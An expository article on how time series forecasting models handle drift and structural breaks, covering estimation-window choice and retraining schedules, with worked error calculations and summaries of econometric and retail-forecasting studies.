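# How forecasting models cope with change over time: time-varying parameters and periodic retraining

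## What it means for a forecasting model to go out of date

Time series forecasting is the estimation of future values of a quantity from a record of its past. A supermarket chain forecasts next week's sales of each product so as to know how much to order, and a grid operator forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand (the load) so as to schedule power stations. The record is a series of observations $y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_t$, usually at regular intervals. The time of the last available observation, $t$, is the forecast origin, and the number of periods from there to the value in question is the horizon, $h$. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, write the problem in one line:

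$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = g(\mathcal{X}_t, \theta)$$

$\mathcal{X}_t$ is everything the model receives as input at time $t$, including recent values of the series and perhaps prices, temperature or the day of the week. The function $g$ turns those inputs into a forecast, and $\theta$ is the set of parameters, such as regression coefficients or the weights of a neural network. Fitting, or training, means choosing $\theta$ so that the function would have forecast the past well. The forecaster then tests the model on later data, because a close fit to the past does not guarantee accurate forecasts.

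A forecasting model relies on the future resembling the past, and its errors can grow when it does not. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) fitted a generalized additive model, a regression that adds up smooth curves for inputs such as temperature and time of year, to French electricity load from January 2012 to August 2019. With its parameters unchanged, the model's forecasts missed by 1.39% on average over the next six and a half months and by 4.83% in the first month of lockdown.

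Forecasters can retrain an outdated model by estimating its parameters again on data that include newer observations. They can also choose a model in which some quantity changes as new data arrive, without refitting. Which approach is better depends largely on what has changed and how fast.

### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the data a model was trained on and that of the data it must forecast. Shift that arises over time is called temporal drift. Statisticians split the distribution into $P(X)$, which describes how often each combination of inputs occurs, and $P(Y \mid X)$, which describes how the outcome depends on the inputs.

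A retailer might predict purchases from the age and income of its customers. If younger families move into the district, $P(X)$ changes, but $P(Y \mid X)$ does not as long as each kind of household keeps buying what it did before. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, call this pure covariate drift. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists replaced sensors and seasonal swings among its usual causes in time series. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) points out that such a change can be large and still do forecasts little harm. The harm depends, though, on how the model behaves outside the range of its training data. Hewamalage and colleagues show machine-learning models failing on a series that keeps rising, because the models had learned from lower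 values and could hardly predict beyond them.

Concept drift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. Suppose a 10% discount on coffee used to raise its sales by 30%, and after a rival shop opens across the road the same discount raises them by 10%. The inputs look as they always did and the forecasts are wrong. (Usage varies. Webb and colleagues apply the term to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, while *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) ties it, as here, to the relation between them.)

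How fast a change happens matters as much as what changes. Read (2018), in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series*, describes the possible changes as paths of the true parameters $\theta_t$ of the process behind the data. In a sudden change, $\theta_t$ has one value before some date $\tau$ and another from then on. Econometricians call this a structural break if the new value lasts. During the French lockdown, for example, the load on every weekday came to resemble that of a Saturday within days. In slow drift, the parameters move by a small step $\Delta_t$ each period, so $\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \Delta_t$. As households replace gas boilers with electric heat pumps, for instance, each degree of cold adds slightly more load than it did the winter before. In an intermediate pattern, the old and new regimes alternate, and the new one becomes steadily more common. Webb and colleagues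 give the example of engineers replacing a faulty sensor, who switch the new one on and off for testing before they rely on it.

Finally, an old regime can return. A shop that holds one-day sales sees the same unusual pattern of demand at each sale, and demand returns to normal the next morning. *Continuous Evolution Pool* (2025) concludes that a model for such data must keep what it learned about the earlier regime so that it can reuse it immediately. A model that adapts by forgetting has to relearn the sale pattern each time. The lockdown was partly a case of this too. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) treats it as a break that did not persist. Its model, which includes an indicator for lockdown dates, estimates that load fell by 5.6 gigawatts in France and 3.3 in Germany, while the level of load otherwise stayed in its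 pre-pandemic range. But those dates were chosen in hindsight, and in April 2020 nobody could have told from the load alone whether the drop was permanent.

Whether a change counts as a change in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and output depends on which inputs the model has. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) gives the difference in public transport use between weekdays and weekends as an example of recurring drift. For a model without the day of the week as an input, the relation between inputs and passenger numbers changes twice a week. Adding the day of the week removes this drift, because one fixed relation then covers all seven days. Much concept drift probably comes from inputs that the modeller left out or could not measure.

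### Inputs, state and parameters

New data can affect a forecast even if the model is not retrained. Hewamalage and colleagues use an older distinction between updating a model, which means running it on new data with the same parameters, and recalibrating it, which means changing its parameters. Updating can work in two ways. The new observations may enter as inputs, as when yesterday's load is one of the variables in today's forecast. Or they may alter a state, a quantity that the model carries forward and recomputes as data arrive. Recurrent neural networks, which process a series one step at a time, have such a state.

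The simplest model with a state is simple exponential smoothing, a method from the 1950s. It keeps a single number, the level $\ell_t$, and uses it as the forecast for the next period. After each observation the level moves part of the way towards it:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}$$

In exponential smoothing, the parameter is the smoothing constant $\alpha$, which lies between 0 and 1. Portland State University's *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting* gives an example with $\alpha = 0.3$. The forecast was 128 and the outcome was 133, so the level, which serves as the next forecast, rises by 0.3 × 5 to 129.5, while $\alpha$ stays at 0.3.

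In this example, a series with no noise stays at 100, then jumps to 120 and remains there. The table shows how far the forecasts of three models are from the new level without retraining. The models are an average of the old data, fitted once; exponential smoothing; and the naïve forecast, which repeats the last observation and so has only an input.

| Observations since the jump | Average fitted once | Exponential smoothing, α = 0.3 | Naïve forecast |
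|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 9.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.6 | 0 |

Without noise, the naïve forecast is easily the most accurate. A slowly drifting mean shows how noise changes the comparison. Suppose the true mean of weekly sales takes a small random step each week, and actual sales scatter around that mean because of noise. The drift ratio, $q$, is the variance of the step divided by the variance of the noise. Let $q = 0.01$, so that a typical step is a tenth the size of the typical scatter. We measure accuracy by the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. A forecaster who knew next week's mean would have an MSFE of 1, in units of the noise variance.

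If a model had the mean exactly right when it was last fitted and has not changed since, its expected squared error after $k$ weeks is $1 + 0.01k$. This is 1.2 after 20 weeks and 2 after 100, and it keeps growing. With exponential smoothing, the expected squared error levels off instead. Let $V$ be the variance of the gap between the level and next week's true mean. Each update multiplies the old gap by 0.7 and adds 0.3 of the new noise, and then the mean takes another step. In the long run $V = 0.7^2 V + 0.3^2 + 0.01$, so $V \approx 0.196$ and the MSFE is about 1.20 every week, without any change to $\alpha$. The naïve forecast is the case $\alpha = 1$, for which the same reasoning gives an MSFE of 2.01.

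So the frozen mean is more accurate than smoothing for the first 19 weeks and less accurate after that. If the mean did not drift at all, smoothing would still have an error of about 1.18, against 1 for the frozen mean, because it would respond to noise. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces this extra error but slows the response to real change. For this kind of drift, the best $\alpha$ can be calculated from $q$, and exponential smoothing with that $\alpha$ is an optimal filter. If $q$ changes, however, the level will keep adjusting at the old rate until $\alpha$ is re-estimated.

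According to a rule of thumb in *Robust Stream Classification*, a changed relation between inputs and output typically requires retraining, while changed inputs are only correlated with the need for it. This rule therefore holds best for models that have no state and few recent observations among their inputs. But recent inputs don't always keep a model accurate. The French load model received the load of the previous day and of the previous week, so its inputs reflected the lower demand within a day. Its errors stayed high because the link between one day's load and the next had changed as well. When Obst and colleagues adjusted the coefficients to lockdown data, the weight on the previous day's load rose for Saturday and fell for working days, most of all for Monday, when load no longer made its usual jump from Sunday.

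Whether a quantity counts as a parameter or a state is partly the modeller's choice. The mean was a parameter in the frozen model and a state in exponential smoothing. Regression coefficients can also become states if the modeller supplies a rule for how they change. Read even sees “no technical difference between modelling states, and tracking concepts”, but the practical difference is considerable. A state can change only in ways that someone has written a rule for in advance, whereas retraining can alter every parameter but needs enough new data to estimate them.

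### Drift that a forecaster could see coming

A state, like a retrained parameter, usually adjusts to a change only after it has happened. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) describe this in *DDG-DA* as a one-step delay, because the model adapts to the latest batch of data, but the distribution has moved again by the time it has to forecast the next one. If the movement follows a pattern, one could forecast it too.

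Li and colleagues plotted how the distributions of stock, electricity load and solar irradiance data changed over time. Neighbouring periods mostly had similar distributions and drastic jumps were rare, so they concluded that much drift is gradual, nonrandom and in some sense predictable. The plots are better evidence that drift is gradual than that it is predictable. The mean in the sales example would also drift gradually, but its next step is random, so the best guess for next week's mean is this week's. Gradual change is enough to justify tracking, but forecasting the change also requires some regularity in its direction. Their experiments are stronger evidence of predictability, because a model trained to anticipate the next distribution improved forecasts in all three domains. All three have daily, weekly or yearly cycles that the model could learn.

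Webb and colleagues are stricter, and count a type of drift as inherently predictable only if something in its cycle is constant, such as its length or starting time. The seasons and a shop's opening hours qualify, but a stock market crash does not. The notebook page *Forecasting Non-Stationary Processes, and Estimating Their Parameters* (2011) explains that every method for coping with drift must assume something about how the drift behaves, because an established trend can always reverse without contradicting any of the earlier data. The assumption may be only that the drift is slow.

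Whether a change can be predicted also depends on which data are used. The lockdown could not be predicted from past French load, but Italy had locked down a week earlier. Obst and colleagues applied the change in the Italian model's coefficients to the French model. Over the first two days, the adjusted model had a root mean squared error of 1,984 megawatts, against 3,005 for the unadjusted model. From mid-April, however, the adjusted model was less accurate, with an average error of 6.09% against 3.12%, because Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand.

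### How forecasters test models over time

The simplest way to test a forecasting model is to hold back the end of the series and forecast it once, from a single origin. Svetunkov (2025) warns in *Rolling Origin* that a poor model may then beat a better one merely because of an outlier or a level shift. Rolling-origin testing repeats the forecast from successively later origins, adding the newly available observations each time, so that the errors come from many dates.

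At each new forecast origin, the tester must decide what the new observations may change. Hewamalage and colleagues report that users of exponential smoothing usually refit the model at every origin, while users of machine learning mostly feed in the new data and retrain only occasionally. A comparison between the two can therefore confuse the effects of the models with the effects of retraining. To separate them, a study has to state its retraining interval, $r$, which is the number of new observations between retrainings, and its estimation window, which is the past data used for fitting. Hewamalage and colleagues also note that even a careful test will grossly underestimate future errors if a break lies ahead and the test period contains nothing like it.

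Many forecasters also handle thousands of series at once. They can fit a separate local model to each series, or fit one global model to many series together. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, works with 28,298 daily series of Walmart sales and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers, each of which would need its own model under the local approach. A global model applies the same parameters to every series, but Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, prove that it can produce the same forecasts as a set of local models, because its forecast for each series depends on that series' past values. The proof doesn't hold if the model receives only the most recent observations, so a global model may need more past observations than a local one. Sharing parameters also makes the inputs more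 important under drift. When demand for a single product changes, even retraining will hardly alter the shared parameters, so the forecast has to adjust through that product's own recent sales.

Comparing errors across series of different sizes requires a common scale, which the MSFE lacks. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is the average absolute forecast error divided by the average absolute error of one-step naïve forecasts on the training data. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) is the square root of the corresponding ratio of mean squared errors. For products that sell only occasionally, the median outcome is often zero. The MASE rewards forecasts of the median, and *On Forecast Stability* (2023) notes that it would favour forecasts of no sales for such products; the RMSSE penalises large misses more heavily. A value above 1 on either measure does not necessarily mean that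 a model is worse than the naïve method, because the denominator comes from forecasts one step ahead, and a model that forecasts four weeks ahead has a harder task.

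## How much past data to train on after a change

Forecasters can retrain a model on an expanding window, which keeps every past observation, or a rolling window, which keeps only the most recent $n$. After a break, observations from the old regime bias the estimates towards values that no longer hold. Excluding them leaves little data, so the estimates have high variance. The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) includes both the variance and the squared bias, so the window that minimizes it may include data that the forecaster knows is out of date.

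### A single break in the mean

Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, consider a series of $T$ observations that scatter around a mean. The mean jumps once, by $\lambda$ standard deviations of the noise, and stays at its new level. A share $b$ of the observations comes after the jump. The forecast is the average of the most recent share $w$ of the observations.

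If $w$ is no larger than $b$, the window holds only new data and the forecast has no bias. If $w$ is larger, a fraction $(w-b)/w$ of the averaged observations comes from the old regime. Each of these is off by $\lambda$ on average, so the forecast is off by $\lambda(w-b)/w$. The average of $Tw$ observations also has a noise variance of $1/(Tw)$, and the next observation has its own noise, with a variance of 1, which no method can remove. For $w > b$ the sum is

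$$\text{MSFE} = 1 + \lambda^2\left(\frac{w-b}{w}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{Tw}$$

If $T = 100$ and $b = 0.1$, the break happened ten observations ago. If the mean jumped by one standard deviation ($\lambda = 1$), the expected squared forecast error is 1 + 0.81 + 0.01 = 1.82 with the full sample and 1.10 with only the ten post-break observations. If it jumped by 0.2 standard deviations ($\lambda = 0.2$), the error is 1.04 with the full sample and still 1.10 with the post-break data. The two errors are equal when $0.81\lambda^2 = 0.09$, or $\lambda \approx 0.33$.

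Windows between these extremes can have a lower error than either. At $\lambda = 1/3$, a window of 18 observations, eight of them out of date, has an MSFE of 1.078. At $\lambda = 1$, the best window has 11 observations and is only slightly better than one with ten. At $\lambda = 0.2$, every additional old observation lowers the error.

A window gives each observation either full weight or none, but there is no good reason to rule out weights in between. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, keep all the data but give less weight to observations from before a break. In the example with $\lambda = 1/3$, the best weight for an old observation is one eleventh of the weight for a new one, and the MSFE falls to 1.055.

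Old data can also help in larger models, though the pattern is less regular. Nocciola (2019), in *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems*, simulated pairs of series linked by a long-run relation. In one experiment with ten observations after the break, adding five old observations made the forecasts worse than adding none, but adding twenty made them better. The best window used all hundred old observations available.

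### Why a recent break is hard to measure

These calculations assume that the forecaster knows both $\lambda$ and $b$. If only $\lambda$ is unknown, the natural estimate of the break is the average of the ten new observations minus the average of the ninety old ones. Its standard error is $\sqrt{1/10 + 1/90} = 1/3$, which equals the break size at which the full sample and the post-break data perform equally well. This equality holds for any $T$ and $b$. The forecaster therefore has to use an estimate that is typically wrong by about a third to judge whether the break is larger than a third.

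More data would make the estimate more precise but less useful. With a hundred observations on each side of the break, the standard error falls to 0.14, but the post-break data alone then give an MSFE of 1.01, so old data could barely improve the forecast. Pesaran and Pick make the same point more generally, that information about a break is good only when it hardly matters.

Dating a break is also a problem, because standard tests cannot find very recent ones. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013) point out in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* that these tests need some data on either side of any candidate date, so they typically treat the last 5% to 15% of the sample as free of breaks.

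Pesaran and Pick measured the cost of not knowing the date in 10,000 simulated samples of 100 observations. They estimated the break dates with a standard procedure and forecast from the data after the last break it found. As a comparison they used a forecast that needs no date, the average of the forecasts from every window between 2 and 100 observations. Combining their results with the formula above gives these MSFEs for a break ten observations ago:

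| Break size λ | All data | Post-break data, true date | Post-break data, estimated date | Average over windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| 0.4 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.09 |
| 0.75 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.48 |

Estimating the break date is worthwhile only for the largest break. At $\lambda = 0.75$ it does little better than ignoring the break, even though knowing the true date would remove most of the error. For the smaller breaks it is the worst method in the table, presumably because it often finds breaks that are not there and leaves only a few observations to average.

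### Methods that need no break date

A rolling window, the simplest of these methods, uses only the latest $n$ observations. All data from before a break are therefore gone after $n$ new observations, but the estimate has a variance of $1/n$ even when nothing has changed.

Exponential down-weighting reduces the influence of older data gradually. Each observation gets $\gamma$ times the weight of the one that follows it, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. In a long series this is the same as exponential smoothing with $\alpha = 1 - \gamma$. In the example with $\lambda = 1$, the old regime still has about 60% of the total weight when $\gamma = 0.95$, and the MSFE is 1.38. The MSFE rises to 1.73 when $\gamma = 0.99$. If there was no break, $\gamma = 0.99$ is better, with an MSFE of 1.01 against 1.03. The result depends heavily on $\gamma$, and the best value depends on the unknown date and size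 of the break.

Averaging over windows, the method in the last column of the table, also puts less weight on older data, because the latest observations are in every window and the oldest are only in the longest ones. Pesaran and Pick prove that when the longest window starts before the break, the averaged forecast always has a smaller bias than the forecast from that window alone. Its variance is slightly higher, which makes the MSFE 1.019 instead of 1.010 when there is no break. The forecaster still has to choose the length of the shortest window, but this matters much less than the choice of $\gamma$.

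They then tried the methods on weekly returns of futures on 20 stock indices, with data up to November 2008. Averaging over windows within the last three years gave the lowest root mean squared error, 3.2% below that of forecasts from post-break data with estimated dates. The difference was statistically significant for 40% of the indices. But the expanding window was only 0.2% worse than averaging, and not significantly worse for any index, so most of the gain came from not relying on estimated break dates rather than from averaging. Weekly returns are a hard test because their noise is very large compared with any plausible change in their mean.

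### Conflicting verdicts on rolling windows

Econometricians disagree about rolling windows. Eklund and colleagues note that Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White advocate them, but also quote Todd Clark and Michael McCracken, who compared many methods on macroeconomic data and found that fixed rolling windows and exponential down-weighting “consistently rank among the worst”, while averaging methods were among the best.

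Their own simulations suggest why both sides can find support. In one design, the mean jumped about once every ten observations, by up to 0.8 noise standard deviations in either direction, and each jump started from the level that the last one had reached. The mean therefore wandered far from its early values, and a rolling window of 20 observations cut the root mean squared error by 52% relative to the full sample. In another design, breaks were equally frequent, but each drew a new intercept between −0.8 and 0.8, so that the level kept returning to the same region. There the same window raised the error by 5%. Averaging over windows cut the error by 35% in the first design and by 1% in the second. (The fitted models differed slightly, since the second also used the previous observation as an input.)

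Results on real series vary in the same way. Eklund and colleagues forecast 94 British and 97 American quarterly series with a first-order autoregression, which predicts each value from the one before. They found breaks in 33 of the British series but only six of the American ones. For Britain, a rolling window of 40 quarters lowered the root mean squared error by an average of 4% in 1992–1999 and 8% in 2000–2008, and averaging over windows lowered it by 8% and 10%. For the United States, the rolling window raised the error by 3% in 1975–1986 and made almost no difference on average in the two later periods. Averaging over windows also raised it by 3% in the first period, but lowered it by 1% and 5% in the later ones.

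A forecaster who uses a rolling window is assuming that the series has moved far from its older values. Averaging relies less on that assumption, so it seems the better default when the forecaster doesn't know how unstable the series is. A forecaster with good reason to expect a large break can do better with a short window.

### A mean that drifts

In the weekly sales example from the previous section, the mean takes a small random step each week ($q = 0.01$), so old data lose their value gradually. Suppose the forecaster predicts next week's sales using the average of the last $n$ weeks, recomputed every week.

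The noise in the average has variance $1/n$, as before. To find the effect of drift, count how many of the $n$ observations miss each step. The step between this week and next week comes after all of them, so it enters the forecast error in full. The step before it is missing from all but the latest observation, so it enters with weight $(n-1)/n$, and so on down to the oldest relevant step, with weight $1/n$. The steps are independent, so their contributions to the variance add up to $q(1^2 + 2^2 + \cdots + n^2)/n^2$, and therefore

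$$\text{MSFE} = 1 + \frac{1}{n} + q\,\frac{(n+1)(2n+1)}{6n}$$

For all but the shortest windows, the drift term is close to $qn/3$. Setting the derivative of $1/n + qn/3$ to zero gives the best window, $n \approx \sqrt{3/q}$. With $q = 0.01$, the best window is about 17 weeks and has an MSFE of 1.121.

| Window (weeks) | Error from noise | Error from drift | MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 2.010 |
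| 5 | 0.200 | 0.022 | 1.222 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.039 | 1.139 |
| 17 | 0.059 | 0.062 | 1.121 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.105 | 1.138 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.172 | 1.192 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.338 | 1.348 |

At the best window, the two errors are almost equal. Any window from 10 to 30 weeks has an MSFE within 0.02 of the minimum. Because of the square root, overestimating $q$ by a factor of four only halves the chosen window. The Kalman filter, which weights past observations optimally for this kind of drift, does better than any rolling mean, with an MSFE of about 1.105.

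The formula also covers sudden changes. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2011), in *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change*, derive it for a mean that jumps at random dates, with $q$ equal to the probability of a jump times its variance. A jump with a standard deviation of 1 that occurs on average once in a hundred weeks therefore gives the same average error, and the same best window, as a step of 0.1 every week. But the errors are distributed very differently over time, because with rare jumps the 17-week window is needlessly short in most weeks and much too long just after a jump.

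Averaging over windows does fairly well in this example and doesn't require knowing $q$. With 100 weeks of data, averaging over all windows from 1 to 100 weeks gives an MSFE of about 1.16, against 1.35 for the full sample. However, Eklund and colleagues show that under this kind of drift, the errors of both methods grow in proportion to the length of the record. A forecaster with many years of data should therefore average only over windows within a recent stretch, as Pesaran and Pick did with their three years of returns.

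### Choosing the window from the data

In practice nobody knows $q$. One solution is cross-validation, which holds back the last part of the sample, forecasts it using training data from each possible starting date, and keeps the date that gives the smallest errors.

Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling window selection for out-of-sample forecasting with time-varying parameters*, developed a more elaborate method for regressions whose coefficients change smoothly. They first test whether the coefficients are constant and use the full sample if the test finds no change. Otherwise they choose a preliminary window by cross-validation and fit a regression to it in which the coefficients follow a straight line over time. The end of that line estimates the current coefficients. It lags behind a trend less than an ordinary rolling estimate does, because it allows for the trend. Finally, they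 compute ordinary rolling forecasts with many windows and choose the window whose forecast is closest to the one based on the coefficients at the end of the line.

In their theory, the best window grows with $T^{2/3}$, so with eight times as much data the best window is four times as long. In the sales example, the best window does not depend on $T$. The results differ because they treat the coefficients as following one smooth path over the whole sample, which makes the change per period smaller in a longer sample.

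Inoue and colleagues applied the method to quarterly American data, with forecasts from 1984 to 2014, and compared it with a fixed window of 40 quarters. For output growth, it often did better, reducing the root mean squared error by 1.3% to 7.7%. It hardly helped for inflation, especially at short horizons, and they suggest this was because the coefficients of the inflation models were too stable. It also did less well in the recession of 2007–2009. Another limitation is that the method chooses one window for all coefficients, although some may change much faster than others.

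In the sales example, choosing the window from data raises the MSFE only slightly if the mean drifts, and by about 0.03 if it doesn't. *Analyzing Cross-Validation for Forecasting with Structural Instability* (Hirano and Wright, 2018) simulates this example, with 100 observations and $q = 0.01$. Cross-validation had an MSFE of about 1.12, as good as the best fixed window. The method of Inoue and colleagues had 1.14, and a window that started at an estimated break date had 1.15. When the mean did not change, cross-validation had 1.04, compared with 1.01 for the full sample.

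Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, warn that trying many windows and then reporting the most accurate one is a form of data snooping, because some window will look good by chance. The forecaster has to choose the window using only data from before the forecast origin, as in the simulations.

The gains can disappear on real data. Hirano and Wright also fitted first-order autoregressions to 210 quarterly American series from 1959 to 2017. Compared with using the full sample, cross-validation raised the average root mean squared error by 1.7%, and using a single estimated break date raised it by 3.7%. The method of Inoue and colleagues made almost no difference. The best method, a variant of cross-validation that averages the possible starting dates with more weight on those that forecast well, lowered the error by only 0.5%. A procedure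 that allowed zero to five breaks selected zero for 68% of the series. Most of the series probably change too little, relative to their noise, for the benefit of a shorter window to outweigh the loss of data.

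## Retraining on a fixed schedule

The rolling average in the previous section was updated every week. Many organisations instead retrain their models on a fixed schedule, such as monthly or quarterly, and use the same parameters in between. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) describes the cycle as accumulating data, retraining, validating and deploying. A forecaster who updates a model in batches like this has to decide when retraining it again is worthwhile.

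On the scheduled date, the forecaster adds the new observations to the training data and, with a rolling window, drops the oldest. Some settings, such as the strength of the penalty on large coefficients, must be chosen before fitting. Searching for good settings takes many trial fits, so forecasters often keep the old ones. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) instead reselects the penalty for a benchmark regression by cross-validation at every retraining. The forecaster can fit the model from scratch or start from the previous parameters. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) does the latter each day. The forecaster then checks the new model on data held back from fitting and replaces the old one.

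Holding back the most recent data for validation makes a new model slightly out of date from the start. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) trains new models every month, using the last month as validation data and everything before it as training data. Unless the forecaster refits the model on all the data after validation, its training data end a month before it is first used.

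### The cost of waiting

In the weekly sales example ($q = 0.01$), an average of the last 17 weeks has an MSFE of 1.121 if the forecaster recomputes it every week. Suppose the forecaster recomputes it only every $r$ weeks. A forecast made $k$ weeks after the last retraining misses $k$ further steps of the mean, which add $qk$ to the expected squared error, as they did for the frozen mean. Over one cycle $k$ runs from 0 to $r-1$ and averages $(r-1)/2$, which gives

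$$\text{MSFE}(r) = \text{MSFE}(1) + \frac{q\,(r-1)}{2}$$

Retraining once a quarter ($r = 13$) instead of every week raises the MSFE from 1.121 to 1.181, and retraining once a year raises it to 1.376. The best window is still 17 weeks, because the error added by retraining less often does not depend on the window's length. Holding back the latest $v$ weeks for validation adds another $qv$ to the MSFE. Holding back four weeks adds 0.04, which is more than the 0.015 added by retraining every four weeks instead of every week.

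If each retraining costs $c$, in the same units as the squared error, the weekly cost of a schedule is $q(r-1)/2 + c/r$. Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives the best interval:

$$r^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{q}}$$

If one retraining counts as much as half a unit of extra squared error for one week ($c = 0.5$), the best interval between retrainings is ten weeks.

| Interval r (weeks) | Cost of waiting per week | Cost of retraining per week | Total |
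|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.120 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.095 |
| 13 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.098 |
| 20 | 0.095 | 0.025 | 0.120 |
| 52 | 0.255 | 0.010 | 0.265 |

Any interval from 7 to 15 weeks costs within 0.01 of the minimum, so a rough guess at $c$ and $q$ is good enough. (Inventory managers use the same square root to decide how much stock to order at a time.)

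Equal spacing is best here because the expected loss from waiting depends only on the age of the estimate. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the general problem, in which the forecaster can retrain on any set of dates and minimises the number of retrainings times the cost of each, plus the sum of the errors. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) adds that the loss from keeping an old model depends on which predictions people request. For example, a shop loses nothing by waiting if demand has shifted only for products it no longer stocks.

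The formula gives an average, but when changes are sudden, the errors cluster after each change. Suppose the mean stays constant except for rare jumps of one noise standard deviation. With weekly retraining, each jump adds about 6.2 to the total squared error by the time the 17-week window contains only new data. With quarterly retraining, it adds about 12.2 on average. Retraining soon after a jump does not help much. If quarterly retraining happens three weeks after a jump, only 3 of the 17 observations are from after the jump, and 68% of the squared error it caused remains for the next 13 weeks.

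All of this applies when the model treats the mean as a parameter. If it treats the mean as a state, waiting to retrain raises the error far less. Exponential smoothing with the best constant for this drift, about 0.095, has an MSFE of 1.105 every week without any retraining. If $q$ rose to 0.04, the old constant would give an MSFE of 1.271, against 1.221 for a re-estimated one. Keeping the old constant would therefore add 0.05 to the MSFE, whereas waiting would add 0.24 to that of the quarterly average under the same drift.

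### Updating the form, the parameters or the state

Exponential smoothing is a family of models. Each model has a level and may also include a trend, a trend that flattens out, or a seasonal pattern. A model's form is its choice of these components, its parameters are the smoothing constants, and its state is the current level, trend and seasonal effects. Forecasters normally update all three at every review period. In *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024) examined which of these updates are worth making.

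Spiliotis and Petropoulos used monthly series from M4, a forecasting competition held in 2018, and daily sales series from its successor, M5. As Katz (2026) describes the design in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, they forecast the monthly data three months ahead from 36 successive origins and reselected the model form every 1 to 12 months. Between those dates they re-estimated the smoothing constants, the initial states (the recursion's starting values), both, or neither. Re-estimating some of these while keeping the form gave accuracy similar to or even better than that of a complete update, with much less computation. They report similar conclusions for popular machine-learning methods.

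Katz then ran a related test on all 47,982 eligible M4 monthly series, refitting the parameters each month to the latest 36 observations and varying how often to search for a new model form. Searching every four months was as accurate as searching every month and took 28% of the computing time. Searching once a year was 0.22% less accurate and took 11% of the time, while keeping the first form throughout was 0.87% less accurate and took 6%. On a sample of 4,000 longer series, keeping the first form was 1.3% to 1.9% less accurate at horizons from 3 to 18 months.

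So the choice of form matters little for these series and can wait. But the result doesn't extend to the parameters, because Katz refitted both them and the state every month under every policy.

### Ten global models on retail sales

Zanotti compared complete retraining with no retraining, using the Walmart and online sales data described earlier (from the M5 and VN1 forecasting competitions, respectively). Of the ten global models, one was linear regression and four were based on decision trees (random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost). The other five were neural networks: a multilayer perceptron, a recurrent network (LSTM), a convolutional network for sequences (TCN), and two networks designed for forecasting (NBEATSx and NHITS). The random forest and the LSTM took so long to train that Zanotti ran them only on the smaller VN1 data set.

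The test period was one year. For the daily series, the models forecast 28 days ahead from a new origin each day, with retraining every 7, 14, 21, 30, 60, 90, 120, 150 or 180 days or not at all. For the weekly series, they forecast 13 weeks ahead, with retraining every 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 13 or 26 weeks or not at all. Each retraining used an expanding window and refitted every parameter but kept the same settings. Zanotti measured the accuracy of point forecasts with the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE).

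Zanotti also tested probabilistic forecasts, which give a range of outcomes and which retailers use to set safety stocks. Zanotti built the ranges with conformal inference, which measures a model's errors on held-back data and adds margins of matching size to its later forecasts. The forecasts were scored by a scaled average loss over 14 quantiles. The 95% quantile, for instance, is the value that sales should stay below 95% of the time. The table gives the scores for five of the models on the daily data; lower is better.

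| Model | RMSSE, weekly retraining | RMSSE, none | Quantile loss, weekly retraining | Quantile loss, none | Hours, weekly retraining | Hours, every 30 days | Hours, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.268 | 0.274 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| XGBoost | 0.738 | 0.736 | 0.245 | 0.254 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| LightGBM | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.247 | 0.252 | 12.3 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
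| Multilayer perceptron | 0.804 | 0.802 | 0.263 | 0.277 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| TCN | 0.849 | 0.845 | 0.272 | 0.284 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 6.3 |

When models went a year without retraining, their point forecasts were less than 5% worse on either data set, and for most models they were no worse. The differences between retraining intervals were not statistically significant on the daily data, but on the weekly data some intermediate intervals were significantly better than retraining every week.

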